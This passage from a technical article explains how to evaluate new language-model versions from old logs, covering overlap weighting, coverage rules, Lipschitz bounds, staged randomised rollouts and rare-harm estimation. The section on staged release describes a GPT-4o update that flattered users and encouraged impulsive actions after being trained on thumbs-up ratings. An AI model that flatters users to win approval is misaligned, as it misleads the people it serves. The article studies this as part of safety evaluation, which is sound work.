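
Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, avoid a cutoff by weighting each person by their probability of receiving the other treatment. People with characteristics $x$ then count in proportion to $e(x)(1-e(x))$, which is largest when the propensity $e(x)$ is one half and falls to zero as it approaches 0 or 1. If outcomes are equally variable in both groups, no other weighting of this type gives a lower variance in large samples.

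Their comparison of medical spending by white and Hispanic Americans shows how much an estimate can depend on the cutoff. With ordinary inverse-propensity weights, the difference was $699 a year. Discarding people with propensities outside 0.05 to 0.95 raised it to $1,326, and narrowing the range to 0.1 to 0.9 lowered it to $1,171. Overlap weights gave $1,264. The choice of method matters less when effects are similar across the population. In a study of 5,735 critically ill patients, the estimated reduction in 30-day survival from a heart procedure was between 5.8 and 6.8 percentage points under all five methods of weighting, trimming or matching.

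In medicine, overlap weights favour patients whose treatment doctors disagree about, so these are often the patients who most need research. For a language model, the equivalent is a borderline request that the old model answered about half the time. Such a request would count 2,500 times as much as one it answered once in 10,000 times. Overlap weights therefore give almost no weight to the requests the old model refused most often, which are probably the ones a safety team most wants to know about.

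### Describing the covered traffic

A restricted estimate is useful only if its readers can tell whom it covers. "Conversations with propensities above 0.1" doesn't tell a hospital whether its patients' questions are included. Oberst and colleagues designed an algorithm called OverRule to replace such a threshold with a short list of readable rules. It has three steps:

1. Find where the data are. The algorithm generates artificial records spread evenly over all possible combinations of features, then learns rules that include nearly all the real records and as few artificial ones as possible.
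2. Within that region, estimate the propensities with any suitable classifier. Mark each record as covered if every relevant propensity exceeds a floor $\epsilon$, usually 0.1.
3. Learn a second set of rules that reproduces those marks, with a penalty for each extra rule or condition. The covered population is everyone who satisfies both sets.

When evaluating a policy, the relevant propensities are those of the responses the new policy could give:

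$$B_\epsilon(\text{new}) = \{x : \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x) > \epsilon \ \text{ for every } a \text{ with } \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) > 0\}$$

In the running example, the result would be a single rule: the question is not about drug dosage.

Oberst and colleagues applied the policy version to records of about 65,000 patients with urinary tract infections. The policy was their interpretation of a published guideline, which recommends one of two first-choice antibiotics, or a third if neither is suitable. The resulting rules covered 42,000 patients, or 64%. As a check, they separately identified 14,000 patients who clearly met the guideline's own criteria, and the rules included 96% of them. An infectious disease specialist found that the rules made clinical sense.

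They also compared high and low opioid doses after surgery. The rules covered 27% of patients and had a balanced accuracy of 0.90, the average of their accuracy on covered and uncovered patients. That accuracy is measured against the classifier's marks, which may be wrong. With different settings, the rules covered 36% of patients in the same data, so the boundary depends partly on the settings chosen. Two surgeons and a medical student found the rules easy to read. A developer would probably most need a version describing the patients who were not covered, but the three readers struggled with that version because it was full of double negatives.

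The first step can also miss a gap. The researchers deleted every man with an irregular heartbeat, about 5% of patients, from a sample of the infection records. At the researchers' recommended settings, the final rules identified the missing group in only 62% of runs.

Newer methods test for the violations directly. PoRT, which *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) applies to psychology, uses regression trees to split people into subgroups with similar chances of treatment, then checks each subgroup for violations. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) builds the check into the estimation method, which gives no effect estimate for subgroups without overlap. For continuous treatments, *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) reports the share of people for whom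 each treatment value is unsupported.

### Rules for conversations

To use OverRule on conversations, a developer would have to change how both responses and contexts are represented. Almost no long reply has a probability as high as 10%, so if each whole reply counted as an action, nothing would be covered. The actions would have to be broad types, such as refusing, answering or calling a tool, and the rules would then establish overlap only at the level of these types.

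The contexts would need yes-or-no features, such as whether the user mentions a child or asks for a quantity. Embeddings are a poor substitute because readers couldn't interpret a rule about the 57th coordinate, and most artificial records spread evenly over hundreds of dimensions wouldn't correspond to any possible text.

The choice of features can hide a gap in coverage. Suppose the old model answered dosage questions about adults and refused those about children. If the only feature is "asks about dosage", the data for that topic will contain both answers and refusals, and the classifier will mark the whole topic as covered. The rules can exclude the questions about children only if someone has thought to include the patient's age as a feature.

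The second step is easier for a developer than for a hospital, because the developer can still test the old model. If that model has a 10% chance of answering a prompt, 30 attempts will include at least one answer 96% of the time.

### Bounds for all traffic

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, keep the original question and split the new policy's value into two parts:

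$$V(\text{new}) = V_{\text{covered}} + V_{\text{uncovered}}$$

The logs determine the covered part, which an analyst can estimate by reweighting. For the uncovered part, the analyst calculates the lowest and highest values that the stated assumptions allow. The weakest useful assumption is that outcomes have a known minimum and maximum. Bad outcomes are scored 0 or 1, so the rate $q$ among the new dosage answers must be between 0% and 100%, and

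$$0.23\% \;\le\; V(\text{new}) = 0.23\% + 4\% \times q \;\le\; 4.23\%$$

The range is 4 percentage points wide because the unsupported share is 4%, and more logs barely narrow it. After adding the covered part's 95% sampling error at each end, the width is about 4.09 points with 100,000 conversations and 4.01 with ten million. Even a small unsupported share matters when the harm is rare. To make the range no wider than a tenth of the 0.23% already found, the developer would need an unsupported share below 0.023%, or about 1 response in 4,300.

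The bounds still show that the new model is worse than the old one, because its rate is at least 0.23% however its dosage answers turn out, and the old model's rate was 0.147%. This assumes that the old model's direct answers and tool calls are a fair guide to the new one's. Showing that a new model is safer would be much harder, because its covered part and unsupported share would have to add up to less than the old rate. That is impossible here, since the unsupported share alone is 4%.

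*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) gives a similar condition for comparing two treatments, which is that the bounds show which is better when the uncovered population is small relative to the effect in the covered population. Susmann and colleagues object to trimming because the result no longer answers the original question, so they use the trimming threshold to decide which cases get worst-case bounds. For example, if the old model answers one dosage question in 10,000, treating those answers as uncovered keeps the range at 0.23% to 4.23%, apart from sampling error in the rest of the traffic.

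A higher threshold widens the bounds but reduces the noise in the estimate for covered traffic. Susmann and colleagues show how to try several thresholds and report the narrowest interval without invalidating it. In their simulations, when overlap was thin, these intervals were narrower than the usual ones and contained the true effect more reliably.

Some comparisons don't need bounds. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) gives the condition under which logs determine the difference between two tool policies even though they determine neither policy's value. The policies must treat the unsupported actions identically, so that the unknown terms cancel. Suppose two candidate systems share a text generator and each answers half of the dosage questions, but one calls a tool for 50% of general questions and the other for 30%. The first system's rate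 is 0.055 percentage points higher, whatever $q$ is. Abstaining when support is missing can prevent the terms from cancelling. In five tests, a policy that always did this could not be ranked exactly against the baseline, and the range for the difference averaged 0.21.

### Limiting how fast outcomes can change

Worst-case bounds allow every new dosage answer to do harm even if very similar questions nearly always ended well. A *Lipschitz* assumption rules this out by limiting how much the average outcome of a response can differ between two contexts:

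$$|\mu(x,a) - \mu(x',a)| \le L\, d(x,x')$$

Here $d$ is a distance between contexts and $L$ is a constant that the analyst chooses. Each covered context then puts bounds on what can happen in an uncovered one, and the nearest covered contexts tend to give the tightest bounds. Khan and colleagues prove that uncovered contexts never tighten each other's bounds, so the analyst only has to compare each uncovered context with the covered ones and keep the tightest bounds.

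Suppose the general questions that the old model answered include some about cold remedies and some about vitamins. Its answers ended badly 1.5% of the time for cold remedies and 0.2% of the time for vitamins. The dosage questions are at a distance of 0.1 from the cold remedy questions and 0.15 from the vitamin questions. With $L = 0.1$, the cold remedy rate bounds $q$ between 0.5% and 2.5%, and the vitamin rate bounds it at no more than 1.7%. Together, these bounds put $q$ between 0.5% and 1.7%.

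| Constant $L$ | Possible harm rate of dosage answers | Possible rate for all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 0.25% to 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 0% to 6.5% | 0.23% to 0.49% |
| 1 | 0% to 11.5% | 0.23% to 0.69% |
| 10 | 0% to 100% | 0.23% to 4.23% |

The data are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from the assumption.

### Two tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues first tested their bounds on a dataset of yeast proteins, each with eight measurements and one of four labels. A policy earned a reward for choosing the right label. The logging policy was a copy of the policy under evaluation, except that it never chose a label to which the evaluated policy gave a probability below 5%. The table gives the share of samples in which the interval contained the true value, to within 0.01.

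| Constant $L$ | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit | 75% | 96% | 99% |

Even the worst-case bounds did not contain the true value in a quarter of the small samples. The bounds leave out the sampling error of the covered part, so an analyst has to add it.

The sudden drop at $L = 2$ has a different cause. The method returns no interval when the fitted outcomes in the covered region change faster than $L$ allows, and the researchers counted this as a miss. At $L = 2$, this happened in only 0.5% of samples with 5,000 records but in 89% of samples with 10,000. A constant that is too low can therefore go undetected in a small log.

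The second test used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random. The researchers simulated a logging policy that withheld half of the articles from users who seemed unlikely to click, then used the simulated logs to evaluate policies that withheld those articles from fewer people. Because the original choices were random, the researchers could also estimate each policy's true click rate directly.

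Using a fitted model's predictions for the cases without overlap overestimated the click rates. With $L = 1$, the Lipschitz intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case intervals, and for the larger constants they consistently overlapped the estimates from the random data. The Lipschitz assumption was useful here, but each user was described by only five numbers, and at most 17% of cases lacked overlap.

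### Choosing a distance and a constant

Conversations are much harder to place on a scale. In the audit by Frias, two opposite instructions had embeddings with a similarity of 0.96. If one instruction always led to harm and the other never did, $L$ would have to be large enough to allow a change from 0 to 1 over that small gap. The developer would then learn nothing from the bounds about any uncovered conversation whose closest covered match had a similarity of 0.96 or less.

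Khan and colleagues warn that with very many dimensions, most points are far apart and the bounds become loose. Under their assumptions, halving the typical error in the estimated bounds can also take $2^{d+2}$ times as many records, where $d$ is the number of features. That is 128 times as many for the five Yahoo features and about 67 million times as many for 24 features.

A distance based on a few features chosen by experts, such as the drug's toxicity or the user's age, would be easier to defend. Experts might also agree that harm never falls as a risk score rises, without agreeing on how fast it increases. Suppose this is true, and a filter made the old model refuse every dosage question above a certain score. If 0.8% of answers just below the cutoff ended badly, $q$ would be at least 0.8% and the overall rate at least 0.26%. This assumption raises the lower bound but leaves the upper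 bound at 4.23%, so it provides no extra reassurance.

The data can show that $L$ is too low but cannot show that it is high enough, because outcomes may change faster in the uncovered region than in the covered one. This is a serious concern for refusals, because if the old model's developers set the refusal boundary where answers start to become dangerous, harm may rise steeply just beyond it. A constant fitted to the permitted side would then be too small.

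Khan and colleagues therefore advise finding the largest $L$ at which the conclusion still holds and asking whether outcomes could change faster than that, rather than settling on one constant in advance. Ma and colleagues make the same calculation with confidence intervals, using ordinary ones where overlap is good and worst-case ones elsewhere, and compare the resulting $L$ with how quickly outcomes change in the covered data. Suppose a developer will release the new model only if its harm rate is below 0.5%. In the example above, that condition holds as long as $L$ is below about 0.52, which means the harm rate could rise by at most 5.2 percentage points between questions about cold remedies and questions about dosage. A pharmacist can dispute that limit more easily than the choice of a weighting formula.

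### Whether wide bounds are any use

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey covering several sciences, argues that a range is the correct answer when the data don't determine a single value, and that a wide range doesn't reflect a weak method. A range of 0.23% to 4.23%, whose upper end is 18 times its lower end, is still a poor basis for a release decision, and a developer who reports it may appear to have learned very little.

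That reply is right about what the logs contain. The bounds also show how much the four reweighted estimates, all at the very bottom of the range, depended on assumptions about dosage answers. But this does little to help someone who has to decide this week whether to release the model.

The bounds are more helpful for deciding what to measure next. All of their width comes from $q$, so even a rough measurement of $q$ would narrow them more than any number of extra logs. If 59 randomly chosen dosage answers were all harmless, the developer could be 95% confident that $q$ is below 5%, which would cut the upper bound from 4.23% to 0.43%. The developer can get those answers through replay if the harm is visible in the text, but otherwise has to give them to 59 users.

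## Randomised exposure to a small share of traffic

Giving 59 dosage answers to users would be a small experiment. A developer can run a similar one across all its traffic by sending a random fraction $e$ of conversations to the new model and the rest to the old one, which creates overlap instead of assuming it. Agarwal and Kakade say that when the new policy is already known, the simplest option is to follow it with some positive probability, such as one half, in every context.

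### A limit on the weights

The pooled log comes from a mixture of the two models, so the probability of a reply is a weighted average of its probabilities under each. Dropping the old model's term from the denominator can only make the ratio larger, which gives a bound in one line:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{(1-e)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x) + e\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{e\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)} = \frac{1}{e}$$

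Hesterberg proposed defensive mixtures in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (1995) to make simulations more reliable. The bound on the importance weights is the same for replies of five tokens and 5,000, and it holds even where the old model always refused.

Suppose the developer sends a random 1% of 10 million conversations to the new model. That is 100,000 conversations, and no weight exceeds 100. In the running example, these include about 4,000 dosage answers. If 2% of those answers end badly, the log will contain about 80 bad outcomes, where the old model's logs had none. The log will also record what users did after reading the answers, which replay does not.

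Even with weights capped at 100, an estimate's precision depends on how many answers have weights near the cap. Agarwal and Kakade give an error bound that uses only the largest weight, which here puts the estimate within 4.3 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. Their sharper bound also uses the variance and gives about 0.03 points, because only the rare dosage answers have weights near 100.

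### What the remaining logs add

The exposed conversations are a random sample of the new model's behaviour, so the developer could simply average their outcomes. In the example, this average is as precise as replaying 100,000 conversations, with a 95% margin of error of 0.034 percentage points. Hesterberg's guarantee for the pooled log is no better. He shows that, for self-normalised and similar estimators, the large-sample variance is at most $1/e$ times the variance from the same number of new-model records. With 10 million records and $e$ at 1%, this bound equals the variance from the 100,000 exposed conversations alone.

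For long replies, the pooled estimate is close to the exposed average. If the models never write the same reply, every exposed record has a weight of 100, every other record has a weight of zero, and the two estimates are equal. If log weights are normally distributed, the old model's records account for about 1% of the total weight at a divergence of 20 nats (0.05 per token over 400 tokens) and more than half at 4 nats.

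The old records help more when the new model keeps the old text generator and differs only in when it refuses, answers or calls a tool. In the example, pooling the old and new records then narrows the margin of error from 0.034 to 0.018 percentage points. Almost all the remaining error comes from the 80 bad dosage outcomes, and the old records can't add to those.

The unexposed conversations also serve as a control group. They show the old model's rate over the same days, so a news story or a school holiday affects both groups alike.

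Carelessly pooling logs from different policies can make an estimate worse. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, give a toy example with one record from each of two logging policies, only one of which resembles the target. When they weighted each record by the policy that produced it, the estimate's variance was 64.27. Discarding the record from the dissimilar policy cut the variance to 4.27.

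Their "balanced" estimator divides by the average of the logging policies, as in the formula above, and requires only that this average cover the new policy. The limit of $1/e$ depends on dividing by the average. If an analyst divides by the old model's probabilities alone, the old model's replies can have the same enormous weights as before.

The balanced estimator isn't always the best. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) derives an estimator with the lowest possible variance, given good predictions of the outcomes. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (Huh and Seo, 2026) replaces the prediction model with a few averages. For two models, these are a two-by-two matrix and two further numbers. All these methods need the probability of each logged reply under both models, and Landesberg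 and Narayan had trouble measuring such probabilities accurately. The average over exposed conversations needs no token probabilities, so it is usually the better choice for long replies.

### What to record

Staged releases usually increase the exposed share over time, so developers need to log the probability, at the time, of assigning each conversation to the model that handled it. Suppose a developer exposes 1% of traffic to the new model in the first week and 50% in the second, with equal total traffic in both weeks. A flu outbreak raises the rate of bad outcomes from 0.2% in the first week to 0.4% in the second, whichever model replies. Pooling the weeks gives a rate of 0.40% for the new model and 0.27% for the old one, although they are equally safe. Weighting each conversation by the inverse of its assignment probability gives 0.3% for both.

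For later evaluation, each record should contain:

- the assignment probability, and whether it applied to a message, a conversation or a user;
- the exact model version and the full system prompt;
- any filter that acted before or after the model, and what the user finally saw;
- the route the request took, including the type of server;
- the sampling settings, and the token probabilities after any discarding and rescaling;
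- the probability that the developer kept the record, if it stores only a sample.

A model's name alone isn't enough to identify what users were exposed to, because a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction to make its models less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, it made their coding worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the instruction was one of three product changes behind six weeks of complaints about the coding tool Claude Code, and the model's weights did not change during that time. Each change reached a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

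Routing can change behaviour too. InfoQ (2025) reported that a routing error at Anthropic in August 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Other bugs appeared only on particular hardware. An analyst who doesn't know which server handled a request can mistake such a fault for a property of the model.

### An early log with recorded probabilities

The advertising company Criteo released a log of this kind in 2016. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the first public dataset for learning from recorded choices that has accurately logged propensities. It covers more than 103 million banner adverts, each showing between one and six products. Criteo's system gave every candidate product a score and drew products at random, favouring those with higher scores. The log contains the features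 of all the candidates, the products shown, the probability of that selection and any clicks. Criteo kept the scoring policy fixed. It stored only a tenth of the adverts that nobody clicked, but analysts can correct for this because the fraction is known.

The researchers built the dataset to test whether algorithms could learn better policies from such logs. On single-product banners, Criteo's policy received 53.5 clicks per 10,000 adverts. The estimated rate was 48.4 for a policy trained to predict clicks and 58.0 (99% interval 54.6 to 61.4) for the best of the newer methods. These estimates come from reweighting held-out records, so they don't show how the policies would have performed with live customers.

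The dataset also shows that correct propensities aren't always enough for a reliable estimate. Criteo's policy could show any selection of products, so the mean weight should have been close to 1 for any new policy. For a policy that picks products uniformly at random, it was 0.98 on single-product banners but 0.37 on banners with five. The log contained too few of the least likely selections, so the researchers limited their benchmark to single-product banners. Sending 1% of traffic to the new policy would have kept its weights below 100, but Criteo wanted a log that could evaluate policies nobody had yet designed.

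### Staged release in practice

OpenAI runs a small randomised comparison, known as an A/B test, before it updates ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how one such test failed to stop a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

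The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. A log from that week labelled only "GPT-4o" would mix at least three different systems.

Randomisation made the comparison fair, but the test measured the wrong outcomes. The update had also been partly trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a test based on the same ratings was likely to favour it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A short test would have trouble detecting such changes even if it measured better outcomes.

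Other companies combine live exposure with earlier checks. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how developers at the digital bank Nubank first test customer-service agents in simulated conversations, which has caught failed tool calls before they reached customers. Nubank still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers. Under GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide*, a new model goes first to the company's own staff, and selected customers can opt out. The guide then recommends extending the model to a growing percentage of "actors", such as users or projects.

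### The cost of learning by exposure

A randomised test exposes real users to the harms it measures. In the example, the 100,000 exposed conversations would produce about 310 bad outcomes, compared with about 147 under the old model. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025, so even a test on 1% of them would have involved five million people.

The results also come too late to inform the decision to expose anyone at all, which must be based on replay, judges and bounds. They can help a developer decide whether to go from 1% of traffic to all of it. The worst-case bounds from the old logs put the new model's rate between 0.23% and 4.23%, so exposing 100,000 conversations could cause up to 4,230 bad outcomes. If the developer starts with 1,000 conversations, the expected number is at most 42. That stage would include about 40 dosage answers, and if all proved harmless,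 the upper bound for the whole deployment would fall to about 0.5%. The developer would then have a better basis for exposing more people, provided it waited long enough for slow harms to appear.

Screening candidates first also saves traffic. Agarwal and colleagues point out that each A/B test uses part of the traffic and should ideally run long enough to cover any weekly cycles in users' behaviour, so a developer can test only a limited number of models.

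The estimate applies only to people who could have been exposed. A random 1% of consumer chats provides no direct evidence about Enterprise customers, and customers who opt out of GitLab's rollout are missing from its results. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give feedback before a launch. Volunteers can find problems, but they aren't a random sample. If 2% of their questions concerned drug dosage instead of 8%, the measured rate of bad outcomes would be 0.27% instead of 0.31%. Reweighting by topic would correct that difference, but it wouldn't correct for any tendency among volunteers to check the model's advice more carefully than other people do.

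Even a random sample can miss effects that depend on how many people use the model. If users share a prompt that makes it give dangerous advice, the prompt will spread further once everyone has access.

### Messages, conversations or users

A developer can randomise single messages, whole conversations or whole users, and the choice determines which effects the experiment can measure. If every message has its own 1% chance of going to the new model, most of the new model's replies will continue conversations that the old model began. The results then show the effect of inserting one reply from the new model, including the user's real reaction to it. They provide little evidence about conversations written entirely by the new model, because the chance that it would write every reply in a five-reply conversation is only 1 in 10 billion. The limit of $1/e$ applies separately to each random assignment,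 so the weight for the whole conversation could reach 10 billion.

Assigning whole conversations restores the limit of 100, and the new model's replies can then influence the user's follow-up questions. But users still bring habits from earlier conversations with the old model, and the product may carry over stored memories of those conversations. For example, a user who has learned that the old model refuses dosage questions may never ask the new model one.

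Assigning whole users for several weeks gives those habits time to change. It is the best of the three designs for estimating how a full release would affect emotional reliance or trust, but it exposes the same people to any harm repeatedly. It also provides less information per conversation, because one person's conversations tend to be alike. If each user has 20 conversations, the 100,000 exposed conversations come from only 5,000 people, and the margin of error has to reflect variation between users.

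### Exposing only low-risk contexts

Khan and colleagues note that randomising can be ethically or financially prohibitive when some actions are dangerous. A developer might therefore use the new model only for general questions and keep the old model for dosage questions. This would test the new model's general answers and tool calls. But the harm rate $q$ of its dosage answers would remain unknown, so the worst-case range for a full release would barely narrow, however many general questions the test included.

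One compromise is to give risky questions a lower but positive probability of exposure. With 1% exposure for general questions and 0.1% for dosage questions, 10 million conversations would yield about 400 dosage answers and about 8 bad outcomes from them, compared with 80 if dosage questions also had 1% exposure. The largest weight would rise to 1,000. Counting only the uncertainty about dosage answers, the 95% interval for the overall rate would run from about 0.26% to 0.39%, far narrower than the worst-case range.

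The developer could reduce the harm further by having a pharmacist check each dosage answer before the user sees it. The outcomes would then depend on the pharmacist as well as the model, unless the pharmacist let the model's answers through unchanged.

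## Rare behaviours and small groups within covered traffic

A behaviour can meet the overlap condition and still be too rare to measure. Suppose the new model does something dangerous once in every 10 million conversations, all of a kind the old model also had. Williams and colleagues use a failure this rare as an example of one that a replay of a million conversations is unlikely to contain. The chance of finding no cases is 90%. A replay of 30 million would contain at least one case 95% of the time, so a larger sample solves the problem. If the behaviour instead depended on a tool the old model lacked, no number of old conversations would be enough.

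### How rare is too rare

If the true rate of a behaviour is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses contain no case of it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 59 harmless dosage answers, it gives an upper limit of about 5% on the harm rate $q$. For the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the limit is 0.43 per 100,000. The rule assumes that the grader catches every case. If the grader misses half, the limit doubles.

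Recognising a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example, and Williams and colleagues relied on their audit only for kinds that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour expected to occur exactly ten times would fall short 46% of the time, so the expected number has to be higher. They accepted a 5% chance of missing anything and divided it among up to ten new kinds of behaviour, which leaves 0.5% for each. Counts of rare events approximately follow a Poisson distribution, so the expected number $\lambda$ must satisfy

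$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!} = 0.005$$

The solution is almost exactly 20. Twenty events in 700,000 responses is 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, which is the threshold the researchers registered. The table shows both rules applied to smaller samples.

| Responses | Upper limit if none are bad | Rate that gives 20 expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 0.0004% | 0.00286% |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% | 0.01% |
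| 7,000 (1% of 700,000) | 0.043% | 0.286% |
| 700 (0.1% of 700,000) | 0.43% | 2.86% |

In a group that makes up 1% of the traffic, a new behaviour could therefore occur in 1 of every 400 responses and still fall below the threshold.

OpenAI's announcement gives a different limit, 1 in 200,000 messages, and states that the method "can't be expected to measure" rarer behaviours. It gives no derivation for this figure. Each of the three earlier deployments supplied about 200,000 conversations, so the figure may be the rate at which a sample of that size contains one case on average. At that rate, such a sample would contain no cases 37% of the time. Even 700,000 responses would have only a 0.3% chance of containing the ten cases the audit needs. A behaviour this rare would still occur 5,000 times a day in a service that answers a billion messages a day.

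Estimates near this limit are very rough. Replay forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce disallowed extremist content in 1.3 of every 100,000 responses. That is about two flagged responses among roughly 200,000 replayed prefixes, and a count of two gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000. The real rate was 4.6 per 100,000, so chance could account for much of the error. Reliably detecting a 50% increase takes about 80 cases from the old model and 120 from the new one. If the behaviour starts at 1 per 100,000, collecting that many takes about 8 million responses from each model.

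### Oversampling the likely cases

A developer who can't grade more responses can choose more carefully which ones to grade. A classifier that takes little compute can pick out the conversations where harm is most likely. The developer then samples these more heavily and gives each a smaller weight, so that the estimate still represents all traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of replay.

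Suppose experts can grade 20,000 replies, and the classifier marks 1% of conversations as high-risk. The new model states a lethal dose in 1% of the high-risk conversations and in 1 in 100,000 of the rest, so the overall rate is 0.011%. A random sample of 20,000 would contain about two cases, and the standard error would be 67% of the rate itself. If the developer instead draws 10,000 conversations from each part of the traffic, the estimate is

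$$\hat p = 0.01\,\hat p_{\text{high}} + 0.99\,\hat p_{\text{rest}}$$

The high-risk half should contain about 100 cases, and the standard error falls to 30% of the rate. A random sample would need about 100,000 replies to be as precise.

Nearly all the remaining error comes from the ordinary conversations. Nine times out of ten, a sample of 10,000 of them would contain no cases, and the estimate would be about 0.010%. A single case would raise the estimate to about 0.020%.

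Every conversation that could be harmful needs a positive chance of being selected for grading, including those the classifier considers ordinary. This is the overlap condition with the selection probability in place of the propensity, but here the developer sets the probabilities and can record them exactly. If the developer grades only high-risk conversations, and the classifier misses a kind of harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 ordinary ones, the developer could report a rate of 0.01% when the true rate is 0.02%. The reported interval would also be misleadingly narrow.

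### Pinterest's daily measurements

The image-sharing company Pinterest has used this approach every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

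$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views the item received that day and $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and both are 1 in production. The small positive constant $\epsilon$ keeps even the lowest-scoring items selectable. Items with no score receive a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the estimate divides each item's contribution by its selection probability.

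Across three policy areas, this sampling found 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can see how efficient the sampling is but can't check the estimates.

The risk score affects only selection, so a poor score should make the estimate noisier without biasing it. In simulations, a severe decline in the score's quality widened the confidence interval by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Relying too heavily on the score does more damage, because the few violations with low scores then carry very large weights. With 10,000 labels, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising $\gamma$ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15% but cut the effective sample size to 8% of the labels. At $\gamma = 4$, the interval was 2.9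 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$.

Oversampling doesn't correct the labeller's mistakes, which matter most when true cases are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of all detections are false. The effect is worse in the lethal-dose example, where a judge with the same false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 10 of the 10,000 ordinary replies and raise the estimate to 0.11%, about ten times the true rate. When an estimate jumps at Pinterest, the team labels the same items again and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the change.

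Pinterest can score an item before sampling it, but the new model's replies don't exist until the developer generates them. The developer could score the prompts for risk and use those scores to choose which ones to run. Alternatively, they could generate new replies to every prompt, score them all with a low-cost method, and have experts grade only a weighted sample. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for safety evaluation. Finding bad examples is useful in itself, but estimating a rate from them requires knowing the probability that the tool selected each conversation.

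### Rare inputs and rare responses

A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses could come from one prompt in a million that always triggers it, or from ordinary prompts that each trigger it one time in a million. Searching for unusual prompts would help in the first case but could miss the behaviour in the second, while asking the same question many times would do the reverse.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often rare inputs would make small language models produce a particular token when the inputs followed a known distribution. The models always chose their most probable token, so the output depended only on the input. One type of method searches for inputs that trigger the token, then reweights them by how likely they were to occur. Another extrapolates from the models' internal activations. Its main version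 splits the activations from sampled inputs into two parts and recombines them to represent inputs that nobody sampled. The search methods worked better overall.

Searching for triggers and recombining activations can both fail when the target is extremely rare. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest targets, the search often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for evidence of safety. Recombining activations tended to overestimate, because it treats the parts it recombines as independent. Their own method, which moves towards the rare region of activation space in stages, was less biased. But recombining activations could score better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a developer might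 for a catastrophic harm.

These methods estimate the probability of a single token. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also look for rare inputs but measure whole responses. They estimate a small probability as the product of larger ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a long response, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce one that never seems to stop, the probability of the last is 1 in 1,000. The method only requires sending prompts and reading replies, and it used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of runaway responses. But its prompts come from a formula that turns random numbers into tokens, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

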